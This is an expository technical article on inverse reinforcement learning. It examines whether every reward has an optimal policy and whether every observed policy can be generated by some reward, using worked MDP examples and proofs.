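# Two assumptions of inverse reinforcement learning from trajectories: that any policy can be generated, and that any reward has an optimal policy

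## What is inverse reinforcement learning, and where do the two assumptions enter?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that models another agent's preferences from its observed behaviour (Arora and Doshi, 2018). Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. IRL starts with recorded behaviour and searches for a reward function that explains it. Stuart Russell raised the problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998), and Andrew Ng and Russell gave it its usual form in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000).

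Inferring a reward function from behaviour requires a theory of how rewards lead to behaviour. Most theories in use rely on two assumptions, which are often unstated. The first is that every reward function has a best way of behaving. The second is that every way of behaving that might appear in the data comes from some reward function.

### States, policies and returns

IRL usually describes the agent's world as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities that give the chance of each next state after each action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function R and a discount factor γ. The discount factor lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Here the sets of states and actions are finite.

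A small example will serve throughout. There are two states, X and Y, and two actions, Left and Right. The starting state is X or Y with equal probability, and so is every later state, whatever the agent does. The rewards are:

| State | Left pays | Right pays |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 3 |

A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. Following a policy produces a trajectory: a sequence s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on, of states and actions. The return of a trajectory is its total discounted reward,

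Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ),

and J(π) stands for the expected return of policy π. In the example, the best policy is plainly Left in X and Right in Y. It earns 1 half the time and 3 the other half, an average of 2 per step. With γ = 0.9 the discounted steps add up to 10, so its expected return is 20.

Two further functions break the expected return down by state. The value V^π(s) is the expected return from state s onwards under π. The action value Q^π(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows π afterwards. The largest action values that any policy can achieve, written Q⋆, satisfy the Bellman equation

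Q⋆(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[maxₐ′ Q⋆(s′, a′)],

where the expectation runs over the next state s′. In the example with γ = 0.9, the future after any step is worth 0.9 × 20 = 18. So Q⋆ is 19 for Left and 18 for Right in X, and 18 for Left and 21 for Right in Y. The gaps between actions, 1 in X and 3 in Y, are just the gaps in immediate reward, because no action in this world affects what comes next. That feature keeps the arithmetic easy, and most real problems lack it.

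The last piece of notation is the occupancy measure, the discounted frequency with which a policy visits each state-action pair:

η^π(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

Expected return is then an inner product, J(π) = Σ η^π(s, a) R(s, a), summed over all state-action pairs. The best policy in the example has occupancy 5 for Left in X, 5 for Right in Y and 0 for every other pair, so its return is again 5 × 1 + 5 × 3 = 20. This formula is useful because it separates what the agent does (η) from what its actions are worth (R), and return is linear in each.

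### The problem, and why anyone would want a reward

In Ng and Russell's version of the problem, the observer knows everything about the MDP except the reward, sees optimal behaviour, and has to recover the reward that the agent was optimising. They considered two cases. In the easier one, the observer knows the whole policy of the agent, which the field calls the "expert" whether it acts well or badly. In the more realistic one, the observer has only a finite set of trajectories and must estimate from them how the expert acts.

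Ng and Russell also pointed out that many reward functions make the same policy optimal, a difficulty that has occupied the field since. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour. They called this problem degeneracy, and suggested choosing, among the rewards that fit, one that distinguishes the observed policy as much as possible from other policies.

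Copying the expert, or imitation learning, is often easier than inferring a reward, but there are two reasons to infer one. First, sometimes the observer wants to know the reward itself. Ramachandran and Amir, who introduced a Bayesian version of IRL in 2007, give preference elicitation as an example. Second, a reward can still be useful when circumstances change. Ng and Russell called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". *Learning from humans*, a 2018 introduction to the subject in The Gradient, illustrates this phrase with driving, where it is hard to write down how much more a pedestrian matters than a stop sign, but human driving contains evidence about it.

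The two-state example shows how transfer can help. Suppose the world changes so that Left always leads to X and Right always leads to Y. A learner that copied the old policy and starts in X will take Left forever, receiving 1 per step, for a return of 10 when γ = 0.9. A learner that knows the reward can plan again, taking Right once for no reward and then receiving 3 per step in Y, for a return of 27. But the learner needs the right reward. If it had inferred a reward of 10 for Left in X, which explains the original behaviour equally well, it would have stayed in X.

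*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares IRL with the econometric methods that estimate people's preferences from their choices over time. It describes work on Google Maps that fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16–24%. It also describes an experiment in which two legs of a simulated four-legged robot were disabled. A policy from an imitation method then failed completely, while a reward from an IRL method let the robot learn a new crawling gait. In economics, researchers used estimated preferences to simulate the effect of lower taxes on new cars in Denmark, where the tax had varied too little to measure the effect directly from past data.

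### Three models of how rewards produce behaviour

An IRL method can infer a reward from a policy only if it assumes some relation between them. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) calls this relation a behavioural model and defines it as a function f from reward functions to policies, where f(R) is the policy of an agent with reward R. The transition probabilities and the discount factor are part of f. Most of the literature uses one of three behavioural models.

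The oldest is optimality. The agent gives positive probability only to actions that maximise Q⋆(s, a) in their state:

π(a|s) > 0 only if Q⋆(s, a) = maxₐ′ Q⋆(s, a′).

This is slightly stricter than requiring the highest expected return, since a policy can choose a bad action in a state it never reaches without lowering its expected return. If two actions are tied for best in a state, any mixture of them is optimal, so f(R) is a set of policies. Skalse and Abate deal with this by recording only which actions the agent takes in each state, not how often it takes them.

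The optimality model fits real data badly. As Rawat and Rust point out, a single action is usually best in each state, so the model predicts that everyone in the same state with the same reward does the same thing. In practice, their actions differ. The two other standard models treat behaviour as random, but less so when more is at stake.

A Boltzmann-rational policy, the model behind Ramachandran and Amir's method, takes each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its scaled optimal value:

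π(a|s) = exp(β Q⋆(s, a)) / Σₐ′ exp(β Q⋆(s, a′)).

The parameter β sets how reliably the agent picks the better action. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and its policy approaches the optimal one as β grows. With β = 1 in the example, the agent takes Left in X with probability e/(e + 1), about 0.73, and Right in Y with probability e³/(e³ + 1), about 0.95. It makes fewer mistakes in Y because a mistake there loses 3 units of reward instead of 1. Its average reward is about 1.79 per step, against 2 for the optimal policy.

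A maximum causal entropy (MCE) policy is the exact solution to a different problem. The agent maximises expected reward plus a bonus for randomness,

E[Σₜ γᵗ (R(sₜ, aₜ) + α H(π(sₜ)))],

where H is the Shannon entropy of the action choice, a measure of its unpredictability, and α is the weight on the bonus. The solution again has an exponential form,

π(a|s) = exp(Q^soft(s, a)/α) / Σₐ′ exp(Q^soft(s, a′)/α),

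but with a "soft" action value that counts future bonuses as well as future rewards:

Q^soft(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[α log Σₐ′ exp(Q^soft(s′, a′)/α)].

*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) called this the most popular formulation of IRL at the time.

In the two-state example, the MCE policy with α = 1 is identical to the Boltzmann-rational policy with β = 1, because no action changes the future and the entropy bonuses cancel. The two policies differ when actions lead to different places. For example, an agent might choose between a room with one exit and a room with two, where neither room gives any reward and every exit leads to the same place. A Boltzmann-rational agent picks each room half the time. An MCE agent prefers the room with two exits, because it gets an entropy bonus for choosing randomly between them. It picks that room with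 odds of 2^γ to 1, or about 65% of the time when γ = 0.9.

It is doubtful that people have any such preference for randomness. Rawat and Rust remark that, to an economist, it is unclear why anyone should care about the entropy of their own policy. Economists derive the same formula by assuming that each person always chooses the best action, but that part of what they care about is hidden from the observer and varies randomly from moment to moment. Skalse and Abate defend the bonus for randomness by appealing to people's limited competence. A traveller who sometimes misses connections may sensibly prefer a slower direct train to a faster route with several changes, and the bonus roughly captures this aversion to plans that a single mistake can ruin.

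### The two assumptions

Both assumptions are properties of the function f.

The existence assumption is that f(R) exists for every reward function R. This means that every reward must have at least one optimal policy under the optimality model, and that the formulas of the Boltzmann-rational and MCE models must yield a policy for every reward. This is a theorem for finite MDPs with γ below 1, but it depends on the agent being free to use any policy.

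The image of f is the set of all policies that f produces as R ranges over every reward function. The policy-realisability assumption is that this set contains every policy that might be observed. Under the optimality model, where several policies can be optimal for the same R, this means the observed policy must be optimal for some R. In its strongest form, the assumption is that the image of f contains every possible policy. Skalse and Abate require only that it contain the image of g, the process that actually generates the behaviour, so that the learner never observes a policy its model rules out. If the model allows only deterministic policies and the expert chooses actions at random, the algorithm's response depends on design details that the theory does not specify.

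Both assumptions enter the usual procedure for MCE IRL, as Rawat and Rust describe it. The algorithm starts from a guess at the reward and computes the policy that the guess implies. This step requires f(R) to exist. The algorithm then works out how often that policy would visit each kind of state and action, compares these frequencies with the expert's record, and adjusts the reward to shrink the difference. It repeats these steps until the frequencies match the record. If the expert's policy lies outside the image of f, no reward will reproduce it, and any answer the algorithm returns will be only the best fit among incorrect rewards.

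A finite set of trajectories may not reveal that an assumption has been violated. Boltzmann-rational and MCE policies give every action some probability, so they could produce any finite set of trajectories that the environment permits. A violation shows up as a poor fit, which an observer has to look for.

The driving experiment in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) used 100 trajectories from a simulated driver with limited attention, who noticed some kinds of obstacle more than others. The researchers fitted a standard inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) model that assumed full attention, tuning its reward parameters, discount rate and two sources of randomness to make the trajectories as probable as possible. Even the best combination could not capture the driver's behaviour. They searched only one family of rewards, so a more elaborate reward might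 have done better, but practical IRL always searches some such family.

Newer methods often relax the behavioural model but still assume policy realisability. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) first assumes that the expert is exactly optimal in the soft, MCE sense, at a level of randomness the learner knows. It then assumes only that the expert behaves as if it had some reward close to its true one, so some reward must still produce the expert's policy. This weaker assumption covers an expert whose randomness differs from what the learner believes, because doubling β has the same effect on behaviour as doubling every reward.

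Policy realisability also does not guarantee that the inferred reward is correct. Suppose an expert in the two-state world has the rewards in the table but is careless in Y, and takes Right there only 73% of the time, the same rate at which it takes Left in X. A Boltzmann-rational model with β = 1 fits this policy perfectly with a gap of 1 between the two actions in each state. The policy is therefore in the image of f, but the inferred gap in Y is a third of the true one.

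Imitation learning has a different assumption with a similar name, expert realisability, which holds that the expert's policy belongs to the set of policies the learner can represent. It does not involve rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) makes a related distinction between behavioural misspecification, where the assumed decision model did not generate the observed policy, and statistical misspecification, where the learner's class of functions is too narrow to represent the quantity being estimated.

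Either kind of realisability can hold without the other. A learner that cannot tell X from Y must act the same way in both, so it cannot represent "Left in X, Right in Y", even though the rewards in the table make that policy optimal. A learner that stores a separate probability for every state and action can represent any policy, including that of an expert who always takes Left in X. But no reward produces that expert's policy under a Boltzmann-rational model with a fixed β.

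## Does every reward have an optimal policy?

Every reward has an optimal policy if the sets of states and actions are finite, γ is below 1 and the agent may use any policy. The proof is short, and it uses each condition for a particular purpose, which shows where to look for exceptions.

### The proof for finite problems

Take any table of action values Q and apply the right-hand side of the Bellman equation to it:

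(TQ)(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)].

The result is a new table, TQ. A table that T leaves unchanged solves the Bellman equation, so the first task is to show that exactly one such table exists.

Suppose two tables differ by at most d in every entry. Then their largest entries in each state also differ by at most d. When T is applied to both tables, averaging over next states cannot increase this difference, the reward R(s, a) cancels, and the difference is multiplied by γ. The new tables therefore differ by at most γd. This makes T a contraction, so by Banach's fixed-point theorem, applying it repeatedly to any starting table converges to its only fixed point, Q⋆. In the two-state example with γ = 0.9, starting from a table of zeros, successive applications of T put the value of the future at 0, 1.8, 3.42 and so on. The correct value is 18, and the error shrinks by 10% each time.

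The second task is to show that acting greedily on Q⋆ is optimal. A greedy policy takes an action with the largest Q⋆ in each state, and there always is one, because a finite list of numbers has a largest member. Write V⋆(s) for that largest value. The Bellman equation then implies, for every action a,

R(s, a) + γ E[V⋆(s′)] ≤ V⋆(s),

with equality if a is greedy. Applying this n times along the trajectories of any policy gives

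E[Σₜ₍ₜ<ₙ₎ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)] + γⁿ E[V⋆(sₙ)] ≤ V⋆(s₀).

As n grows, the second term vanishes, because γⁿ goes to zero and V⋆ is bounded. So no policy earns more than V⋆(s₀), and the greedy policy earns exactly that. This holds for every starting state, so the greedy policy is optimal from all of them. The bound also holds for policies that remember the past, so memory brings no advantage. The lecture notes in RL Theory's *The Fundamental Theorem* derive this last point from the fact that, for any policy with memory and any start distribution, some memoryless policy has the same occupancy measure and therefore the same expected return.

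The argument extends to the two noisy models with little extra work. The Boltzmann formula turns a finite table Q⋆ into probabilities directly. The MCE model replaces the maximum in T with the soft maximum α log Σ exp(Q/α), which also changes by at most d when its inputs change by at most d, so the contraction argument still holds.

### Ties, and states the agent never visits

The proof shows that at least one optimal policy exists, but f(R) can contain many when actions tie. Ties are common, and RL Theory points out that duplicating an action in every state is enough to create them.

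A tie-breaking rule turns this set back into a single policy. Skalse and Abate consider it natural to assume that the agent takes all optimal actions with equal probability. This assumption also reduces degeneracy, because the zero reward then explains only the uniformly random policy instead of every policy. But it may not be true of the agent, and an agent who splits a tie 70 to 30 violates it. Skalse and Abate therefore also describe a more cautious approach, in which the agent has a fixed rule that the observer does not know, and the observer accepts only conclusions that hold for every possible rule.

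The optimality model is stricter than maximising expected return because it applies even in states the agent never visits. In the changed version of the two-state world, Left always leads to X and Right always leads to Y. Suppose the agent starts in Y. The policy "Left in X, Right in Y" stays in Y forever and earns 30 when γ = 0.9, which is the most any policy can earn. This policy maximises J but fails the stricter definition, because in X it goes Left and earns 10, when moving to Y would earn 27.

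In IRL, the choice of definition determines what the observer may infer. Knowing that the expert would take Left in X is evidence about the reward under the strict definition, but not under the weaker one. This expert's trajectories never include X, so they cannot show what it would do there. Skalse and Abate assume that every state is reachable, but that does not remove the problem, because X is reachable here and the expert still never goes there.

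In an ordinary MDP, a policy that is optimal from every starting state is also optimal for any distribution over starting states, because the return under a distribution is an average of the returns from each state. This can fail in a robust MDP, where the agent plans for the worst transition probabilities in some set. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) constructs a policy that is optimal from each known starting state by combining the optimal policies for each, and distinguishes this from a policy that is optimal for every start distribution.

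### Rewards with no optimal policy

The simplest example of a reward with no optimal policy has one state and infinitely many actions, n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, where action n gives reward 1 − 1/n. Each action gives less reward than the next. With γ = 0.9, repeating action n gives a return of 10 − 10/n, so returns can get arbitrarily close to 10, but no policy reaches 10. Most of the proof still holds. If a supremum (the least upper bound) replaces the maximum in T, then T is still a contraction and Q⋆ still exists, but there is no greedy action because no action attains the supremum. Feinberg and Shwartz, in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a handbook on MDPs, write the Bellman equation with a supremum for this reason, and call an action "conserving" if it attains the supremum.

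A different step fails when there is no discounting. Suppose that in state n the agent can stop, which pays 1 − 1/n and ends the problem, or wait, which pays nothing and leads to state n + 1. Waiting one more step before stopping always pays slightly more. The Bellman equation has a solution, V⋆ = 1 in every state, and the greedy action is always to wait. But an agent that always waits earns nothing, the worst possible result. The term that γⁿ removed from the proof stays at 1. With γ = 0.9, an optimal policy does exist, and an agent starting in state 1 does best to stop in state 4, for a discounted return of about 0.55. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore mention in *Reinforcement Learning* that γ can be seen as "a mathematical trick to bound the infinite sum", and in this example it determines whether there is an optimal policy.

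The stopping problem has only two actions per state, but its infinitely many states are essential. According to Feinberg's *Total Reward Criteria*, Blackwell and Krylov proved that finite problems have memoryless optimal policies even without discounting, if the expected sum of positive rewards is finite.

In other models, a policy's value is its long-run average reward per step. For finite MDPs an optimal policy again exists, but with infinitely many states there may be no optimal policy that is deterministic and memoryless. *On the existence of optimal stationary policies for average Markov decision processes* (Xia, Guo and Cao, 2020) discusses an example from a textbook by Martin Puterman. In state i the agent can stay, for a reward of 1 − 1/i, or move on to state i + 1, for a reward of 0. A deterministic, memoryless policy either ends up staying in some state i forever, averaging 1 −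 1/i, or moves on forever, averaging 0. A policy with memory can average 1 by staying i times in state i before moving on, so that the steps spent moving become ever rarer.

Randomness can replace memory in this example. A memoryless policy that moves on from state i with probability 1/(i + 1) also stays i times on average, and its long-run average is also 1. So whether an optimum exists can depend on which policies the model allows.

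Xia and colleagues note that some problems have no optimal policy of any kind. Making staying permanent, so that an agent that stays once in state i must remain there, creates such a problem. Every policy's average reward is then a mixture of 0 and values of 1 − 1/i, so it is always below 1, although the supremum is 1. Uncertain transitions can have the same effect. *Beyond discounted returns* (2023) describes a robust MDP in which, for any ε between 0 and 1, some memoryless policy guarantees an average reward of 1 − ε, but no policy, with or without memory, guarantees 1.

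### Conditions that guarantee an optimum

Most existence theorems outside the finite case rely on compactness and continuity. Compactness means, roughly, that a sequence of choices cannot approach a limit that is not itself available. Continuity means that the return does not jump at the limit. With both properties, the proof is short, as Xia and colleagues show. The proof starts with a sequence of policies whose returns approach the supremum. Some subsequence converges to a policy by compactness, and that policy's return equals the supremum by continuity.

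Two deterministic policies count as close if they agree on the first k states for a large k. With finitely many actions in each state, the set of these policies is then compact, so an optimal one exists if the average reward is a continuous function of the policy. It is not continuous in Puterman's example, because the policy that always moves on averages 0, while a policy that agrees with it on the first k states and then stays averages more than 1 − 1/k. If staying in state i instead gives a reward of −1/i and moving on gives 0, the average reward has no such jump, and always moving on is optimal.

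For discounted problems, *On the Convergence of Optimal Actions for Markov Decision Processes* (2015) traces the standard conditions for an optimal policy to exist to Manfred Schäl, who required compact action sets and transition probabilities that vary continuously with the action, in one of two senses. Setwise continuity means that the probability of every set of next states varies continuously. Weak continuity requires this only for the expected value of every bounded continuous function of the next state. For example, if a robot moves to exactly the position it chooses, the transitions are weakly continuous but not setwise continuous, because the probability of landing on a given point jumps from 0 to 1 when the robot chooses that point. The reward must also satisfy a condition. If a sequence of actions converges and their rewards converge too, the limiting action's reward must be at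 least the limit of those rewards.

Even a compact action set and continuous transitions do not guarantee an optimal policy if rewards are unbounded. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) gives an example with the actions 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Action 1/n leads to a state with reward n with probability qₙ, and otherwise to a state with reward 1. Action 0 always leads to the state with reward 1. If qₙ = 1/n, the expected reward of action 1/n is 2 − 1/n before discounting. As n grows, the probability of receiving the reward n goes to 0, but the reward grows just as fast, so the expected reward approaches 2 without reaching it. Action 0, the limit of these actions, gives a reward of only 1.

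Compact action sets are not necessary. For setwise continuous transitions, Hernández-Lerma and Lasserre replaced them with a condition on costs. Stated for rewards, the condition is that for any given amount, the actions with at least that reward form a compact set. The reward 1 − 1/n fails this condition, since every action from 2 onwards has a reward of at least 1/2. If we subtract n/100 for effort, only finitely many actions reach any given reward, and the best is action 10, with a reward of 0.8. Feinberg and Kasyanov (2020), in *MDPs with Setwise Continuous Transition Probabilities*, study infinite-state problems with possibly noncompact action sets under discounted, undiscounted and average costs. For undiscounted stopping, *Dynamic Programming without Contractivity* (2026) rules out endless postponement by assuming, among other things, that the process is certain to reach, in finite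 time, states where any optimal policy stops.

These conditions restrict the reward as well as the environment, but IRL assumes that every reward has an optimal policy. This assumption is false when there are infinitely many actions. In a one-state problem with any infinite set of actions, a reward can assign 1 − 1/n to the nth action in a sequence of distinct actions and 0 to all others. No policy is then optimal, because the rewards get arbitrarily close to 1 without reaching it. This can happen even if the action set is compact, because the reward need not be continuous. With infinitely many actions, the assumption can hold only for a narrower class of rewards, such as continuous rewards on a compact set.

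### What a missing optimum does to IRL

A policy's feasible reward set contains every reward under which the policy is optimal. A reward with no optimal policy is in no policy's feasible set, so an IRL method that assumes the expert is exactly optimal can never return it, regardless of the expert's behavior or the amount of data.

Suppose an expert has the reward 1 − 1/n and settles on action 1000. A method that assumes exact optimality implies that no action is better than 1000, but action 1001 is better by about one part in a million. That particular error is harmless, and RL Theory calls the absence of greedy actions "just annoyance", since approximately greedy ones usually suffice. This is a fair judgement if the goal is to control a system, but the loss is greater if the goal is to learn the expert's preferences. The feasible set includes a reward of 1 for action 1000 and 0 for everything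 else, but excludes the true reward, under which all large n are nearly as good. If action 1000 later becomes unavailable, actions 999 and 1 are equally good under the first reward.

### Two repairs

One repair is to ask only for near-optimality. A policy is ε-optimal if its value is within ε of the supremum in every state. In the 1 − 1/n example with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, repeating any action from 100 onwards qualifies, so the true reward can now explain an expert who settles on action 1000. (The same relaxation serves for learning from imperfect experts.)

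Requiring only ε-optimality makes the reward more ambiguous. If we divide all rewards in the original two-state table by 1000, returns range from 0 to 0.02, so every policy is ε-optimal for ε = 0.1. Any bounded reward becomes compatible with any behaviour once it is scaled down enough, so ε is meaningful only if the observer fixes the scale of the reward.

IRL usually requires one memoryless policy that is near-optimal from every state, and such a policy does not always exist either. For a single starting state, some policy always comes within ε of a finite supremum, by the definition of a supremum. Feinberg reports that memoryless policies within ε of the supremum from every state exist in discounted problems with countably many states and bounded rewards, and Harrison (1972), in *Discrete Dynamic Programming with Unbounded Rewards*, replaced the bound on rewards with weaker conditions.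 In undiscounted problems with non-negative rewards, such policies may not exist, but Donald Ornstein's theorem gives a memoryless policy that earns at least 1 − ε times the supremum from every state.

The other repair is to assume noisy behaviour, as the Boltzmann-rational and MCE models do. With finitely many actions this works well: a single policy replaces the set of tied ones, and no action has to be best. With infinitely many actions, the formula may not define a policy at all. In the 1 − 1/n example with γ = 0.9, Q⋆ is 10 − 1/n for action n, so the normalising sum is

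Σₙ exp(β(10 − 1/n)).

Every term is at least exp(9β), and there are infinitely many terms, so the sum diverges. The MCE model fails for a related reason. An agent that chooses uniformly among the first N actions gets an entropy bonus of α log N at each step, which grows without limit as N does, so there is no maximum. Noise also creates failures for rewards that have optimal policies. Every policy is optimal for the zero reward, but over infinitely many separate actions, neither the zero reward nor any other bounded reward has a Boltzmann-rational policy.

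The two noisy models differ on the undiscounted stopping problem, where Q⋆ is 1 − 1/n for stopping and 1 for waiting. The Boltzmann formula has only these two terms, so it gives a well-defined policy, which stops with probability close to one half in later states. The MCE agent has no best policy, because it can increase its total entropy bonus without limit by spreading its stopping time over more and more states.

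Regularisation over infinitely many actions therefore also requires the normalising sum (or integral) to be finite. It is finite if rewards fall quickly enough as n grows, or if action values are bounded and the actions form a bounded interval. Weighting each action by a reference distribution, such as 2⁻ⁿ for action n, also makes the sum finite for any bounded reward. But the reference distribution is then part of the behavioural model, and it can outweigh the reward. With these weights and β = 1, the agent in the 1 − 1/n example takes action 1 most often, about 35% of the time, even though it is the worst action available.

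## Can every policy be produced by some reward?

Policy realisability is the assumption that every policy is produced by some reward. Whether it holds depends on what it means for a reward to produce a policy. If the policy only has to be optimal, the assumption holds trivially, because a constant reward makes every policy optimal. If the policy has to be the only optimal one, some reward produces each deterministic policy, but none produces a stochastic policy. The noisy models can produce every policy that gives each action some probability, but no deterministic policy. These results assume finite sets of states and actions and γ below 1.

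### Optimal and uniquely optimal policies

Every policy is optimal for the zero reward, so policy realisability, taken literally, is always true under the optimality model and gives the observer no information.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) constructs a more informative reward for any policy. The reward is 0 for each action that the policy sometimes takes in a state and −1 for every other action. The policy has a return of 0, and no policy can do better. If the policy is deterministic, it is also the only optimal one. Adding 1 to every reward does not change which policies are best, so a reward of 1 for the policy's own action and 0 for all others works equally well. With this reward and γ = 0.9, "Left in X, Right in Y" has a return of 10 from either state, and a policy that sometimes acts differently in a state has a return of less than 10 from that state.

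No Markov reward, meaning one that depends only on the current state and action, makes a stochastic policy the only optimal one. Suppose an optimal policy takes both Left and Right with positive probability in some state s. Its value there is a weighted average of Q⋆(s, Left) and Q⋆(s, Right), which can equal the larger of the two only if they are equal. Both actions are therefore optimal, and so is a policy that always takes Left in s. The result also holds when policies are judged by expected return J. If the agent ever reaches s, the same argument applies, and if it never does, changing its action there does not change J.

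Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, give the example of rock-paper-scissors, where no Markov reward makes playing each move a third of the time the only optimal policy. Players usually randomise in that game because an opponent can exploit a predictable player. This reason does not apply in an MDP, because its transition probabilities do not depend on the player's policy. A stochastic policy can still be one of many optimal policies, but only if the actions it mixes are exactly tied, and even the smallest change in the reward for one of them breaks the tie.

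### Which sets of policies can be the optimal ones?

Skalse and Abate also characterise which sets of policies can be exactly the optimal policies for some reward. A set qualifies if and only if it consists of all policies that take only allowed actions, given some list of allowed actions for each state. For any such set, a reward of 0 for allowed actions and −1 for all others makes exactly its members optimal. Conversely, the optimal policies for any reward form such a set, because they all share the same Q⋆ and the optimal actions in each state are those with the largest Q⋆.

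The two-state world has four deterministic policies, which form 15 non-empty sets. In each state, the optimal action can be Left, Right or both, so only 3 × 3 = 9 of these are possible sets of optimal policies. With three states and two actions, only 27 of 255 sets are possible, and with four states, only 81 of 65,535.

These limits matter to an observer who watches several experts with the same reward. Suppose some always keep to the left of a path and others always keep to the right. Any reward that makes both habits optimal also makes it optimal to weave from side to side, so no reward explains why none of the experts weave. The problem disappears if the state includes the side the walker is on, because a reward can then favour staying on it.

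Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, studied a similar question from the point of view of someone designing a reward for a learning agent. The designer names a set of acceptable deterministic policies. A reward succeeds if these policies all have the highest possible value from a fixed start state and every other deterministic policy has a lower value. In one of their counterexamples, the only acceptable policy includes a choice of action in a state the agent never reaches. Another policy that differs only in that state has the same start-state value, so no reward can make one better than the other. Under the stricter definition of optimality, a reward of 1 for the acceptable policy's actions separates the two.

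The other counterexample is the task of taking each action in exactly one state, which resembles XOR. In the two-state world, the designer would accept "Left in X, Right in Y" and "Right in X, Left in Y", and reject "always Left" and "always Right". A policy's return is what it earns in X plus what it earns in Y, so the two accepted policies together earn as much as the two rejected ones. If both accepted policies earn the maximum, both rejected ones must too. The stricter definition gives the same answer, because listing the allowed actions in each state cannot produce this set of policies.

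Defining optimality by start-state value also allows some sets of optimal policies that the stricter definition rules out. For example, an agent might be able to either stop immediately with reward 0 or continue to a second state, where Left gives reward 0 and Right gives reward −1. Three of the four deterministic policies have a return of 0 from the start state: the one that continues and then goes Left, and the two that stop, which differ only in what they would do in the second state. No choice of allowed actions for each state produces exactly those three policies.

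Abel and colleagues also consider a weaker requirement, that every accepted policy have a higher return than every rejected one. In the two-state world, this lets a designer accept everything except "always Right", using a reward of 1 for Left and 0 for Right. The XOR task remains impossible because the two pairs of policies still have the same total return. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, gives a geometric explanation. One reward and a threshold can separate the two groups only if no average of the accepted occupancy measures equals an average of the rejected ones. Two rewards, each with its own threshold, can separate some groups that one reward cannot. For example, with γ = 0.9, a designer can require the discounted number of uses of Right to be between 2 and 8. This accepts the two XOR policies, whose discounted count is 5, and rejects "always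 Left" and "always Right", whose counts are 0 and 10.

Failures of this kind are common. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of policies for each setting they tested, mostly in environments with four states and three actions, and used a linear program to check whether any reward fitted each set. In nearly every setting, some sets had no fitting reward, and the share that had one fell as the policies in a set became more different from each other. Rewards also often cannot express full rankings of policies. In a two-state environment in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, they can express only half of the strict rankings of the four deterministic policies. In ordinary IRL, however, the observer needs a reward only for the one policy in the data.

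### Noisy behaviour and the inversion formula

For the maximum causal entropy (MCE) model, a formula turns any policy that gives every action some probability into a reward that produces it. Write V(s) for the soft value of a state, α log Σₐ exp(Q^soft(s, a)/α). Taking logarithms of the MCE policy gives α log π(a|s) = Q^soft(s, a) − V(s). Substituting Q^soft(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] and solving for the reward gives

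R(s, a) = α log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)].

So far, V is the soft value of a reward that the observer does not know. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that the formula works for any function V at all. (They write λ for α.) To see why, choose any V, define R by the formula, and compute

Σₐ exp((R(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)])/α) = Σₐ π(a|s) exp(V(s)/α) = exp(V(s)/α).

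The last step holds because the probabilities sum to 1. The chosen V therefore solves the soft Bellman equation for R. The same contraction argument that proves an optimal policy exists also proves that this equation has only one solution. So V is the true soft value, and π is the MCE policy.

Suppose the expert takes Right 80% of the time in some state. With α = 1 and V = 0 everywhere, the formula gives rewards of log 0.8 = −0.223 for Right and log 0.2 = −1.609 for Left, a difference of 1.386. The negative signs are not meaningful, because they depend on the choice of V. With γ = 0.9, setting V to 10 everywhere adds 10 − 9 = 1 to every reward, which makes the reward for Right positive but leaves the difference at 1.386.

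The Boltzmann-rational model can produce the same policies. Any table of numbers Q is the optimal table for some reward, namely R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)]. The observer can therefore set Q(s, a) = log π(a|s)/β and compute the reward from that.

### Why a perfect fit proves little

If the observer places no restrictions on the reward, the MCE model fits every policy of this kind perfectly, so no such policy in a single environment can be evidence against the model. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the expert is maximising anything. Rawat and Rust call log π(a|s) a "trivial estimator" of the reward, since it always fits and only restates the expert's policy. This reward also makes V equal 0 in every state, which, as Cao and colleagues point out, treats the expert as myopic.

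If the reward is unrestricted, anything else that shaped the expert's choices also appears in it as a preference. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of methods for modelling travel, gives the example of an inferred preference for staying at home that really reflects childcare or inaccessible transport. Systematic mistakes also appear as preferences, as with the expert who was careless in Y.

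A change of environment can reveal the difference between rewards that fit equally well. Take the version of the two-state world where Left always leads to X and Right always leads to Y, and an expert who takes Right 80% of the time in both states. With α = 1 and γ = 0.9, two choices of V give these rewards:

| Choice of V | Left in X | Right in X | Left in Y | Right in Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in both states | −1.61 | −0.22 | −1.61 | −0.22 |
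| 0 in X, 10 in Y | −1.61 | −9.22 | 8.39 | 0.78 |

Both rewards produce exactly the observed policy. Under the second, the expert dislikes going Right in X but does it to reach Y. If the expert is moved to the original world, where the next state is random whatever it does, the first reward predicts that it will still go Right in X 80% of the time, while the second predicts that it will do so about once in 2,000 times.

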